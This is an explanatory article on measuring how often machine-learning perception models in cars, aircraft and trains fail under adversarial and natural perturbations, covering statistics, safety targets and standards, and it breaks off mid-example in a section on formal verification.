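# Measuring how often, and under what conditions, machine-learning models fail under adversarial perturbation in safety-critical systems

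## Failure rates, perturbations and operating conditions

A machine-learning model is a function fitted to examples rather than written by a programmer. A road-sign detector, for example, takes a camera image and returns the signs in it, each with a confidence score. Such models can be very accurate on ordinary inputs and still err when the input changes slightly. Researchers have studied this weakness intensively since 2013, when Christian Szegedy and colleagues made an accurate classifier change its labels for photographs by altering them so little that people could hardly see the difference. Most of that research is about whether an attacker can find such a change. Engineers who build cars, aircraft and railways have to show that dangerous failures are rare enough, so they need to know how often a model fails and under what conditions that rate holds.

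In *Effects of Real-Life Traffic Sign Alteration on YOLOv7*, Riya, Hoque and colleagues (2023) trained the object detector YOLOv7 on European road signs and then covered parts of stop signs with patches that looked like snow. The detector's confidence fell as the patches covered more of the sign. It missed the sign altogether when the patches hid the upper part of the octagon, even though they covered relatively little of the sign, but not when they covered the same amount along the bottom.

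This experiment involved no attacker, and similar problems occur on the road. *Tracking the Elusive Stop Sign*, a news item from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports a talk in which Andrej Karpathy, then head of AI at Tesla, described Autopilot's trouble with stop signs behind foliage. According to Tesla's Model X manual, the car's stop-sign control may not work as expected when a tree or large vehicle obstructs the sign.

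The snow experiment partly shows how a detector's miss rate for stop signs varies with the amount of snow, its position on the sign, the viewing angle and the light. It does not show how often a detector misses a stop sign that the car has to obey.

### Deliberate and natural perturbations

A perturbation is a change to a model's input, deliberate or natural, that should not change the correct output. Snow on a stop sign qualifies as long as a driver could still recognise the sign. If the snow hides the sign completely, no detector could succeed, so evaluators have to decide how to treat such cases. *Multi-Modal Traffic Sign Detection with Semantic Attributes for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes one approach, in which a classifier grades how much of each sign is covered, from 0% to 100% in steps of 25%, and the evaluators leave out signs whose defining features are hidden. This scores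 the detector more fairly, but the score then omits junctions where the stop sign is hidden and the car must still stop.

Researchers usually cap the size of the perturbations they consider. The cap is the perturbation limit, a distance with the symbol ε (epsilon). For an image whose pixels have brightness values between 0 and 1, two distances are common:

- The L∞ distance is the largest change to any single pixel. Under an L∞ limit, no pixel may change by more than ε.
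- The L2 distance is the ordinary straight-line distance: square the change in each pixel, add the squares and take the root.

A defence that holds under one distance measure need not hold under another, as *Critical Checkpoints for Evaluating Defence Models Against Adversarial Attack and Robustness* (2022) warns. In a greyscale image of 100 by 100 pixels, brightening every pixel by 0.01 gives an L∞ distance of 0.01 and an L2 distance of 1, while turning a single black pixel white gives a distance of 1 on both measures. Neither measure closely matches human eyesight. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) point out that images at the same L2 distance from an original can look very different, and that shifting an image sideways by one pixel, which people barely notice, usually produces a large distance.

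An adversarial example is a perturbed input that the model gets wrong although it got the original right. Gilmer and colleagues prefer a wider definition, any input that an attacker has designed to cause a mistake, but most robustness tests use the narrower one. Whether an attacker can produce an adversarial example depends on the threat model, which *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) defines as the adversary's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The goal may be any error or a particular one, such as reading a stop sign as a speed limit. A white-box attacker has access to the model's internals, while a black-box attacker can at most send it inputs and see its outputs.

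Researchers disagree about what capabilities to assume an attacker has. Someone who wants cars to run a stop sign can put a bag over it or knock it down, as Gilmer and colleagues observe. Neither act stays within a limit of ε per pixel or requires knowledge of machine learning. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) concedes that robustness within such a limit does not imply robustness to realistic attackers, but argues that testing for it is still useful because a model that fails within the limit will almost certainly fail against them too. If that is right, failing the test is stronger evidence about how a model will fare against realistic attackers than passing it.

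Natural perturbations come from weather, dirt, lighting, sensors and data links. *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (Wang, Ai et al., 2024) follows a German standard, DIN SPEC 92001-2, in separating robustness to deliberate attacks (adversarial robustness) from robustness to unintended changes such as blur, rain, snow, brightness shifts and transmission distortion (corruption robustness).

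Adversarial and natural perturbations can look identical, but they differ in their cause. In *Fall Leaf Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Classification*, Etim and Szefer (2024) pasted leaves onto images of road signs and searched over positions, sizes and rotations for a placement that fooled a classifier. A maple leaf changed the classifier's label for their stop sign, but oak and poplar leaves did not. Wind could in principle put a maple leaf in the same spot, and the perturbation would then be natural.

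How to measure a failure rate depends on whether the perturbation is accidental or deliberate. An observer could count how often wind drops leaves, and most leaves land where they do no harm. An attacker looks for the harmful spot, so the rarity of such spots gives little protection. A test of the model can measure how often an attack works once someone attempts it, but not how often people will attempt it, which depends on their motives and opportunity.

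### Four questions about robustness

*Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning* (Zhao, 2025) distinguishes four meanings of the question "Is the model robust?" for a given input and perturbation limit. We can answer all four versions using just a toy sign detector.

Suppose an image of a sign has ten pixels, each with brightness 0.50, and the model outputs "stop" if at least one pixel has a brightness of 0.45 or more. The L∞ limit is 0.1, so each pixel can range from 0.40 to 0.60. The model fails only if all ten pixels fall below 0.45. If each pixel changes independently and every change between −0.1 and +0.1 is equally likely, a single pixel falls below 0.45 with probability 1/4, and all ten do so with probability (1/4)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,048,576.

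| Question | Kind of answer | Answer for the toy sign |
|---|---|---|
| Does a failing perturbation exist within the limit? | Yes or no | Yes: darken every pixel by 0.1 |
| How large is the radius within which nothing fails? | A distance | 0.05 |
| How bad is the worst error within the limit? | A loss, meaning a measure of how wrong the output is | The brightest pixel is at 0.40, which is 0.05 short of the threshold |
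| What share of perturbations fail? | A probability | About one in a million |

The toy model fails the first question, even though only a tiny share of perturbations cause an error. An attacker who knows the rule can cause one in a single attempt, while random noise would take about a million attempts on average.

The first three questions concern worst-case robustness, that is, whether any perturbation within the limit makes the model fail, and how near or how severe the failure is. The fourth concerns probabilistic robustness, the probability that the model stays correct when the perturbation comes from a stated distribution. In symbols, for an input x that the model f classifies correctly,

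PR(x, ε) = Pr[ f(x′) = f(x) ],

where x′ is a random perturbed version of x within distance ε. The failing share is 1 − PR.

The failing share depends heavily on the stated distribution. Suppose the lighting on the toy sign changes, so that all ten pixels darken or brighten together by the same amount, between −0.1 and +0.1. With the same model and limit as before, the failing share is now 1/4. Mangal, Nori and Orso (2019), in *Robustness of Neural Networks*, proposed probabilistic robustness because the inputs near a given image are not equally likely in the real world, and a failure on a very unlikely one may be acceptable where nobody is attacking. The same reasoning implies that a failing share computed from the wrong distribution can be badly misleading.

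Real networks behave rather like the toy example. In *PRBench*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained an image classifier in the standard way on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. It labelled 94.85% of unaltered test images correctly, but its accuracy fell to 0% under the strongest attacks. When the researchers instead drew perturbations uniformly at random within a radius of 0.03, the images the model had originally classified correctly stayed correct 97.64% of the time on average.

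That average covers considerable variation. For roughly one in ten of those images, more than 1% of the random perturbations caused an error. The average fell to 47.07% at a radius of 0.12, and to 30.6% with Gaussian noise.

Which question deserves an answer depends on who or what causes the perturbation. Zhao ties the worst-case questions to security and the probabilistic one to safety and reliability, where it is enough to keep the risk below an acceptable threshold. That seems broadly right, though a car on a public road faces both weather and vandals. There is also a practical difference. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* notes that a few hundred or a few thousand random samples are often enough to estimate average behaviour, whereas sampling cannot establish the worst case. (Very small failing shares need special estimators.)

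### From failing inputs to failure rates

A failing share describes a single input, but safety engineers need a measure for a system in use, and its form depends on how the system works. For systems that run continuously, such as flight-control software, Zhao gives the failure rate as the usual measure, meaning failures per unit of exposure, such as an hour, a mile or a flight. For systems that act only when called on, such as the emergency shutdown of a nuclear plant, the usual measure is the probability of failure on demand, which is the probability that the system fails on a given occasion when it is needed.

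A failure rate per sign can be converted to a rate per flight hour using the number of signs encountered per hour. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) gives the example of an aircraft braking aid that has to recognise No Entry signs at an airport, and assumes an average of two signs and four hours per flight. If the aid missed one sign in 1,000, it would miss one every 500 flights, or every 2,000 flight hours.

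It may seem odd to speak of probability at all here. A model that has stopped learning is deterministic, as Pai points out: the same image always produces the same answer, right or wrong. The chance lies in which image comes next. Pai accordingly defines the model's probability of failure as the total probability of the inputs on which it errs,

P(failure) = Σ P(x), summed over every input x that the model gets wrong.

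This formula requires P(x), which is how often each input x occurs. Reliability engineers call this description of how a system is used an operational profile. Nobody can list every possible image, so in practice the profile covers types of operating condition. The overall failure probability is then the average of the failure probabilities in each condition, weighted by how often that condition occurs.

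How often each operating condition occurs can affect the overall failure rate as much as the model does. The pedestrian detector in *Occlusion for Free* (2026) missed 3% of fully visible pedestrians and 27% of largely hidden ones. If these were the only two kinds of pedestrian and one in twenty were largely hidden, the detector would miss 4.2% overall. If one in four were largely hidden, as might happen on a street full of parked vans, the same detector would miss 9%.

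The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of stated conditions in which a system is designed to operate, such as motorways in daylight and dry weather. Pai also applies the term to the model, to describe the inputs it must handle, and treats how often those inputs occur as a key part of the description. The operating envelope is the range of conditions in which the measured failure rate or error stays under a set limit.

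Designers specify a system's operational design domain (ODD), but they have to find its envelope by testing. Riya and colleagues found that their detector still recognised a stop sign with high confidence when the sign was turned more than 45 degrees away from the camera, and began to miss it beyond 70 degrees. This locates the edge of the envelope only roughly, and they used too few images to estimate a failure rate there. If the ODD of a car with this detector included signs at 80 degrees, the ODD would extend beyond the envelope, and the designers would have to improve the model, add another source of information or narrow the ODD.

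### How much a run without failures can show

In an ordinary test without snow, Riya and colleagues' detector found all nine stop signs. That is weak evidence of a low failure rate, because a detector that misses 10% of signs would still find all nine about 39% of the time, assuming independent detections.

Let p be the unknown probability of failure in one trial, and let the trials be independent with the same p. The probability of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p were large, a clean run would be a surprise. The 95% upper confidence bound is the value of p at which a clean run has a probability of only 5%:

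(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.0

For small p, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p, and so

p ≈ 3/n.

The zero-failure rule, often known as the rule of three, gives an upper bound on the failure probability when a test produces no failures. After 300 trials without failure, the data are compatible with a failure probability of up to about 1%. For nine trials the approximation is crude, and the exact formula gives an upper bound of 28%, so a detector that misses more than a quarter of all stop signs could still, with some luck, have found all nine.

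Aviation requires the probability of its most severe failures to be on the order of one in a billion. Demonstrating a rate that low takes about three billion trials without a failure, because the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after n such trials is about 3/n. If each trial is an hour of operation, this would take one vehicle about 342,000 years, or a fleet of 10,000 vehicles operating continuously about 34 years. A single failure during the n trials raises the bound to about 4.7/n. Testing must also start again for each new version of the model, unless the engineers can argue that experience with the old version still counts.

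The assumptions are at least as hard to satisfy as the required number of trials. Ten thousand video frames of one stop sign amount to far fewer than ten thousand independent trials. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, object more generally that a single failure probability with independent trials rarely suits machine-learning components, because their performance depends so strongly on the situation. The bound also holds only for the distribution that produced the trials. Three million trials with independent noise and no failures would support a failing share below one in a million, roughly the true figure for the toy sign, but would provide no information about failures at dusk or under attack.

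### Why benchmark accuracy is not a failure rate

Developers mostly report accuracy on a benchmark, a fixed collection of test inputs with known answers. Subtracting that accuracy from 100% gives the share of test images or labelled objects that the model gets wrong, not a failure rate per hour or mile. A detector that is right on 99.9% of frames and processes ten frames a second is wrong on 36 frames an hour. Those frames could amount to 36 incidents, one or none, depending on how the errors cluster and how the rest of the vehicle responds to them.

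A benchmark also has its own mix of conditions, which depends on how its images were collected. Herd and colleagues tested a recent detector, YOLOv12, on 10,000 images from the driving collection BDD100K. It found 65% of the 24,650 people in the whole set, and a sample that large makes the figure look very precise. In fog at dawn or dusk, it found 5 of 22 people. The 95% confidence interval for that rate runs from about 8% to 45%, which suggests that detection is much worse in fog but is too wide to show how much worse. The interval also treats the cases as independent, which people in the same picture are not. The overall figure doesn't show the poor performance in fog or the shortage of data on it, and it would be the right average only for a car that met fog as often as the collection does.

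Finally, accuracy scores don't measure harm. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) notes that the usual scores count every misperception as equally hazardous. Many are harmless, as when a detector misses a stop sign in one frame and finds it in the next, or misses a sign on a road that the car is not going to take. Pai's braking aid collects detections over a window of twelve images before it confirms a sign, so a single missed image need not mean a missed sign. But if the same patch of snow covers the sign in all twelve images, the detector may well fail on all of them. Zhao treats safety as a property of the whole system, including its redundancy, fail-safes and human oversight. Gilmer and colleagues, who approach the question from security, similarly argue that a self-driving car must cope with a missing sign however good its detector is, because stop signs blow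 over in the wind and some junctions lack the signs they should have.

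## How low the failure rate must be

The more harm a failure can do, the rarer it must be. *Understanding AI Risks in Transportation* (Yu, Hulse and Irshad, 2024), a US government white paper, defines risk as a combination of the probability of a hazardous event and the severity of its outcome. It adds that very few studies have assessed the particular risks that AI brings to transport. The numerical targets are much older than machine learning and were written for other kinds of component.

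### Targets in aviation and industry

Aviation safety engineers classify failure conditions by their worst credible effect. A failure condition is a state of the aircraft that one or more failures can cause, such as a missing warning or a loss of braking. For large passenger aircraft, each class has an upper limit on average probability and a development assurance level, which sets how strictly developers must work.

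| Severity | Typical effect | Limit per flight hour | Assurance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, some discomfort | 10⁻³ | D |
| Major | Much smaller safety margins, possible injuries | 10⁻⁵ | C |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 10⁻⁷ | B |
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁹ | A |

The limit of one in a billion per flight hour comes from accident history. Large aircraft once had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and failures of on-board systems caused roughly a tenth of those accidents, or 10⁻⁷ per hour. Regulators assumed that an aircraft has about 100 potential catastrophic failure conditions and divided this rate among them, which gives a limit of 10⁻⁹ for each condition. For the simplest single-engined aeroplanes, the US regulator accepts 10⁻⁶.

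Other industries often use IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems. It defines four safety integrity levels (SILs), each with one failure limit for systems that work continuously or often and another for systems that have to act no more than once a year.

| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Probability of failure on demand |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ |
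| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ |

The aviation limits are averages over all the conditions an aircraft meets, including rare ones such as snow. Deliberate attacks have no known frequency, so they can't be included in such an average, and security engineers use separate standards for them. One example is ISO/SAE 21434 for road vehicles, which grades how feasible an attack is instead of giving its hourly rate.

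### Why ordinary software has no failure probability

Engineers mostly apply these numbers to hardware. Pumps, sensors and circuit boards break at rates that manufacturers can measure, and engineers use a fault tree (a diagram of how individual failures combine) to calculate the probability of the whole failure condition from those rates. Software fails because of programming errors rather than wear. An error is present in every copy from the first day and causes a failure whenever the software receives inputs that trigger it. EASA, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, accordingly writes in its Concept Paper on machine learning (Issue 2, March 2024) that software reliability "is not quantified per se".

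Developers follow a prescribed process instead. DO-178C, the usual standard for airborne software, has 26 objectives at level D and 71 at level A. If developers meet them, regulators accept that dangerous errors are unlikely enough, and the fault tree contains no failure rate for the software. Testing could not demonstrate a rate as low as the strictest limits require.

Drone regulation makes a similar substitution. EASA's *AMC & GM to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2025) describes a method that translates the highest allowable rate of losing control of the drone into requirements for design, production, staff and operations. Operators mainly have to show that those requirements are met.

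Assurance by process is a poor match for learned components. The process is supposed to find and remove errors, but the developers of an image detector expect it to be wrong on some inputs even if they have done everything properly. Some of the usual checks also become impossible or uninformative. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* points out that engineers cannot trace a neural network's weights back to requirements. Engineers can measure how much of an ordinary program's code their tests exercise, but a single test case can reach 100% coverage of a neural network because every input exercises all its neurons to some degree.

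Standards writers have not quite settled how to respond. The industry standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE are jointly drafting ARP6983/ED-324, a standard for machine learning in aviation. Their presentation *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) describes a deployed model as software that is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified. It also equates safety in machine learning with performance at thresholds and the acceptance of some error. These positions are hard to combine because a model with an accepted error rate is expected to be incorrect sometimes.

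EASA's guidance is more explicit. Where a quantitative safety assessment is required, an applicant's performance metrics should give a conservative estimate of the probability of each failure mode. EASA acknowledges that relating probability in machine learning to safety analysis is challenging. In response to this provision, Ranieri, Lecis and Castaldi (2025), in *AI Safety*, connect the metrics of a two-class classifier to its failure modes, so that engineers can derive requirements for the metrics from the safety assessment.

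### From an aircraft target to a miss rate per image

Pai derives a failure limit for a braking aid that has to recognise No Entry signs at an airport. A missing alert counts as a minor failure condition because the pilot is also looking out for signs, so the limit is 10⁻³ per flight hour, or 4 × 10⁻³ over a four-hour flight. The fault tree allots a tenth of that, 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight, to signs that the learned component misses. An aircraft encounters two signs per flight on average, so Pai halves this to 2 × 10⁻⁴. Pai states this target per taxi operation, but the halving makes it in effect a limit per sign.

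The detector gets twelve images of each sign, a number that depends on how quickly the aircraft can stop. At the maximum taxiing speed of 30 knots, the aircraft covers about 46 metres during the three seconds allowed for the pilot to react, and about 20 metres while braking. The detector has to work at distances of up to 85 metres. That leaves about 19 metres, or 1.2 seconds, to find the sign.

The component confirms a sign if the detector finds it in at least six of the twelve images, in any order. It therefore fails if the detector misses the sign in seven or more. Let p be the probability of a miss in one image, and suppose that the misses are independent. The number of misses then follows a binomial distribution:

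P(sign not confirmed) = Σ C(12, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 7 to i = 12,

where C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images out of twelve. For p = 0.1, the terms are:

- seven misses: 792 × 0.1⁷ × 0.9⁵ ≈ 4.7 × 10⁻⁵
- eight misses: 495 × 0.1⁸ × 0.9⁴ ≈ 3.2 × 10⁻⁶
- nine or more misses: about 2 × 10⁻⁷

If misses are independent, the total is 5.0 × 10⁻⁵, or one unconfirmed sign in 20,000. This is a quarter of the permitted 2 × 10⁻⁴, which the total would reach at p ≈ 0.124. Pai therefore requires a miss probability of at most 0.1 per image, which leaves some margin. The requirement is lenient, since the detector may miss one sign in ten in single images, but it depends on the assumption of independence.

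The next step is to find out how many test images it takes to show that a detector is good enough. Pai uses Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a measured average is likely to stray from the true one, whatever the distribution of the data. The required number n of independent samples is

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²),

where ε is here the tolerated difference between the measured and true miss rates (not a perturbation limit) and δ is the accepted probability of a larger difference. Pai sets ε at 0.012, half the gap between 0.1 and 0.124, and δ at 0.001. The answer is 26,393 images. If a detector misses 10% of them, its true miss rate is below 11.2% with at least 99.9% confidence. Pai notes that other statistical methods could reduce the number. The usual normal approximation, for example, gives about 6,800 for a miss rate near 10%.

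### When the misses come together

Twelve images taken within little more than a second show nearly the same scene, so the misses are not independent. Pai acknowledges this but argues that the requirements remain valid, because the binomial model is used only to set them and whoever verifies the component has to use realistic, dependent image sequences. Pai also argues that random behaviour lies between a perfect detector and one that always fails, so requirements derived from it describe the worst tolerable case.

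That second argument seems wrong, as a simple calculation shows. (The calculation is this reference's own, not Pai's.) Suppose that the detector misses some signs in all twelve images, perhaps because snow covers them or their paint has faded. Let q be the share of encounters with such signs. For all other signs, the misses are independent with probability 0.1. Then

P(sign not confirmed) = q + (1 − q) × 5.0 × 10⁻⁵.

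To keep this below 2 × 10⁻⁴, q can be at most about 1.5 × 10⁻⁴, or one sign in 6,700. A share this small has no visible effect on the miss rate per image. Detectors with the same miss rate of 10% per image can therefore differ enormously in how many signs they fail to confirm:

| How the misses occur | Signs not confirmed |
|---|---|
| Independently, with probability 10% everywhere | 0.005% |
| Independently, with probability 8% in nine encounters out of ten and 28% in the tenth | 0.27% |
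| In every image for 1% of signs, and independently for the rest | 1.0% |
| In every image for 10% of signs, and never for the rest | 10% |
| *Pai's target* | *0.02%* |

The second row may be the most realistic. Every sign in it can be detected, and misses are independent given the conditions. Yet if one encounter in ten happens in rain or at dusk, where the miss rate is 28%, the component's failure rate is thirteen times its target. A limit on the average miss rate is therefore not enough. Limiting the miss rate to 0.1 in each condition would help, but it would not rule out individual signs that the detector always misses.

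To bound q at 1.5 × 10⁻⁴, testers would need full image sequences from about 20,000 separate encounters, with no sign missed for an entire sequence. More images do not necessarily meet this requirement. If testers took the 26,393 images in sequences of twelve, they would cover about 2,200 encounters. Even if the detector never missed a sign for an entire sequence, the zero-failure rule would only bound q at about 1.4 × 10⁻³, nine times too high. If they took each image from a different encounter, the samples would be independent, but testers could not tell a momentary miss from a lasting one.

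Pai's requirements include the target of 2 × 10⁻⁴ itself, so a detector with clustered misses would fail verification if the testers checked that target directly on enough real sequences. The weakness is treating the single-image requirement as a substitute for that target.

Lasting perturbations, such as dirt on the lens, cause clustered misses of this kind. Pai leaves robustness to future work and proposes dividing the tolerable error per image into one part for abnormal inputs and another for ordinary ones. This division would have the same weakness unless it accounted for how long each perturbation lasts.

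### Obstacle detection for driverless freight trains

Independence matters even more in rail, where designers hope to meet a strict target by combining several mediocre detectors. Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023), in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System for GoA 4*, studied unstaffed freight trains running at up to 120 km/h. The hazard is that the system reports a clear track when there is an obstacle. They set the tolerable rate at 10⁻⁷ per hour, which corresponds to SIL 3, reasoning that a collision with a freight train endangers fewer people than one with a passenger train.

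Their design uses modules with two channels, each with its own camera. One channel interprets images with a neural network, and the other uses conventional image-processing software. The module reports an obstacle if either channel does. The researchers concluded from published results that either kind of channel would currently miss at least 2% of obstacles, and they assumed 4% in their worked example.

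The calculation has three steps:

1. If the two channels fail independently, a module misses an obstacle with probability 0.04 × 0.04 = 0.0016.
2. The train meets an obstacle or degraded camera images twice in 24 hours. One module alone would therefore produce about 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ dangerous misses per hour, over a thousand times the tolerable rate. (The paper prints 6 × 10⁻⁵, which does not match its own inputs.)
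3. With three independent modules, and a rule that the train brakes unless all three report a clear track, the rate is (2/24) × 0.0016³ ≈ 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour.

The result is about 300 times better than the target, and nearly all of the improvement comes from multiplying the miss probabilities of six channels. Suppose instead that all six miss a small share of obstacles together, such as dark objects at night. At two encounters a day, that share could be at most 1.2 × 10⁻⁶, or about one obstacle in 830,000, before the hazard rate exceeded 10⁻⁷. To demonstrate this by the zero-failure rule, testers would need about 2.5 million different obstacles. (This calculation, too, is not in the paper.)

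Gleirscher and colleagues propose a way to test the assumption that the channels are independent. They would identify which pixels each channel relied on for its decisions and apply a chi-squared test, a standard statistical test for association, to the two sets. If the test finds a dependence, the developers retrain or redesign the network. This check is sensible, but it gives only limited support for independence. Two channels can rely on different pixels and still both miss the same dark object, and a test on an ordinary sample would be unlikely to detect a dependence that affects one obstacle in a million.

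Bad weather is the obvious common cause of failure across the channels. The researchers expect dense fog to produce images without shapes, and snow or sandstorms to produce images resembling white noise. At least one channel should detect this and trigger an emergency stop. That covers perturbations severe enough to blind the cameras, but light snow or glare could lower the contrast in all six cameras without triggering a stop.

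They also propose a test for kinds of obstacle that the network does not recognise, based on the coupon collector's problem of how many random draws it takes to get every type of coupon at least once. The researchers divide the images that the network recognises as obstacles into classes, and draw random obstacle images until every class has appeared. They then calculate how many more draws it would take for a hypothetical unrecognised class with a given small probability to appear. If no such class appears in those draws, they conclude with a stated confidence that none exists. The number of draws needed rises roughly in inverse proportion to the probability of the missing class, so the test cannot feasibly rule out very rare classes.

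The European railway standards do not yet allow this kind of argument. They accept redundancy as protection against random hardware faults, but do not cover failures from imperfect training. Gleirscher and colleagues therefore rely on ANSI/UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products, which covers such failures but sets no numerical targets. They also recommend checking the network for adversarial examples before starting the statistical tests, because the tests must be repeated after every retraining.

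### What aviation guidance requires for perturbations

Under EASA's Concept Paper, applicants should verify that a trained model stays stable when its inputs fluctuate, for example through sensor noise, and that it is robust in adverse conditions such as snow and fog. The stability checks should cover the whole operational design domain. Applicants should also test inputs from outside that domain and "adversarial" cases, which EASA defines broadly as cases that do not follow from the requirements but may affect the component's behaviour. EASA suggests searching for adversarial cases with optimisation tools, as an attacker would, and then retraining the model on the cases found.

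None of these provisions sets a failure rate under perturbation. An applicant needs a failure rate only where the safety assessment is quantitative, and that rate covers the component's failure modes in general. The applicant could include fog and sensor noise by weighting each by how often it occurs. An adversarial case found by an optimiser has no comparable weight, so adversarial testing yields a list of weaknesses to repair.

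European authorities have avoided the most difficult targets by restricting where learned components may be used. EASA will initially not accept learned components that contain items at assurance levels A or B, and the draft of ARP6983/ED-324 also goes no higher than level C. Since level C usually applies to failures with major effects, the strictest target for a learned component is now typically about 10⁻⁵ per flight hour. Thirty-five aircraft flying continuously for a year without a failure would be enough to support that rate, whereas supporting 10⁻⁹ would take 10,000 times as many flight hours.

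The draft standard covers only supervised learning that ends before the system enters service. It leaves out information security, and therefore largely excludes deliberate attacks. A separate report on security is in preparation. In August 2025 the committee aimed to publish the standard in June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* page lists it as a draft with a target publication date of 31 December 2026.

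In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration decides case by case. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe an early example, a small neural network from Collins Aerospace that suggests an efficient cruising altitude. The developers chose this function because a failure would have only minor consequences. It is at level D, and the pilot can ignore the advice.

EASA is also turning its guidance into rules. Its mandate for this work, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, ties it to the EU's AI Act. In November 2025 the agency published a first proposal, NPA 2025-07, which contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI and is expected by EASA to maintain the current level of safety. *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reports that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply the framework to the individual areas of aviation. In June 2026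 EASA published a draft third issue of the Concept Paper, which it says adds further techniques such as reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. In a paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) lists robustness testing among the evidence that applicants should supply and wants the effort to be proportionate to the risk, but does not give a failure rate.

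### Road vehicles and general standards

The main safety standard for vehicle electronics, ISO 26262, covers malfunctions such as a broken sensor or a software bug. ISO 21448 covers failures that occur without a malfunction, such as when a detector works as designed but misses a snow-covered sign. It requires manufacturers to identify triggering conditions, such as low sun or heavy rain, and to show that the remaining risk is acceptable. Manufacturers choose their own acceptance criterion and derive a validation target from it, for example a number of hours or kilometres without a certain kind of failure. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, extends both standards to AI components. It treats robustness as one of the properties for which manufacturers may need to set requirements, but does not prescribe a general failure rate.

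The EU's 2022 regulation on approving fully automated vehicles has the closest thing to an official number for roads, an indicative criterion of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, based on accident data for existing vehicles. Manufacturers may use other measures if they can justify them. The figure applies to the whole vehicle, so manufacturers must work out themselves how much of it to allot to perception errors in bad weather.

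International vehicle regulators are still discussing how to treat attacks on AI. GlobalAutoRegs' *Comments on AI-09-06* (2026) records that France wants to keep "adversarial input manipulation" in a table of AI risks that a United Nations working group is preparing.

The ISO/IEC 24029 series deals specifically with the robustness of neural networks, but it is a guide to methods and contains no pass thresholds. Part 2 covers formal methods, which can mathematically prove properties of a network. The draft of Part 3 defines stability as the ability to produce an unchanged output "under specified perturbations on input". Anyone applying this definition has to specify the perturbations and decide how often the output may change.

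### How far the EU AI Act applies

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Providers must state accuracy figures in the instructions for use, make the systems as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and take suitable measures against attacks, including adversarial examples. The article sets no numerical thresholds, but it requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods.

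The EU Artificial Intelligence Act uses different terminology from researchers. According to *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), machine-learning research treats unwanted changes in output as a question of robustness, whether or not the cause is adversarial. The Act deals with errors and faults under robustness and with attacks under cybersecurity. Technical standards are supposed to fill in the details. iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* (2026) lists a draft standard on cybersecurity. Once the EU has cited such a standard in its Official Journal, products that comply with it are presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements.

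For most vehicles, though, Article 15 does not apply directly. Cars, aircraft and trains have their own EU safety laws, and the Act exempts products under those laws from most of its provisions. Instead, the Commission must take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it adopts new detailed rules under those laws. Article 108 imposes this duty for aviation, which is why EASA's 2025 proposal refers to that article.

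*Testing Autonomous Vehicles and AI* (Fernández Llorca et al., 2025) describes a further difficulty for cars. The requirements apply to AI that serves as a safety component, and EU machinery law, for instance, reserves that term for parts the product can function without, such as an emergency stop. In a self-driving car, nearly every part that matters for safety is also needed for driving. The AI Act defines the term more broadly, to include any component whose failure endangers people, but the researchers think lawmakers still need to clarify which AI systems in a car count as safety components.

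The European Commission gives the original start dates for the high-risk duties as 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amendment has also postponed these dates, to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk, including safety components in road traffic management, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A traffic-light controller could therefore come directly under Article 15 from December 2027. For a car's sign detector or a train's obstacle detector, equivalent duties will begin only when the Commission has written them into the rules for that kind of vehicle.

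## Mathematical proofs of robustness

Testers can try millions of perturbations and still miss the one that makes a model fail. Formal verification can rule out such failures for a single input. A verifier is a program that analyses the network's arithmetic to cover all perturbations up to a set size at once. If it finds a proof, none of those perturbations makes the model fail on that input, so the failure rate is zero however they are distributed. The proof does not extend to larger perturbations or to other inputs.

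### How a verifier works

A neural network consists of units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, adds the results, and applies a function to the sum, most often the ReLU, which keeps positive sums and turns negative ones into zero. The verifier starts from the range of values each input can take and calculates, layer by layer, the range of values each neuron can produce. If the correct class has the highest score everywhere in the final ranges, the proof is complete.

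Take a network with two hidden neurons that judges a sign by the brightness of two areas, a and b:

h₁ = max(0, a − b)

h₂ = max(0, 2b − a)

score = h₁ + h₂ − 0.2

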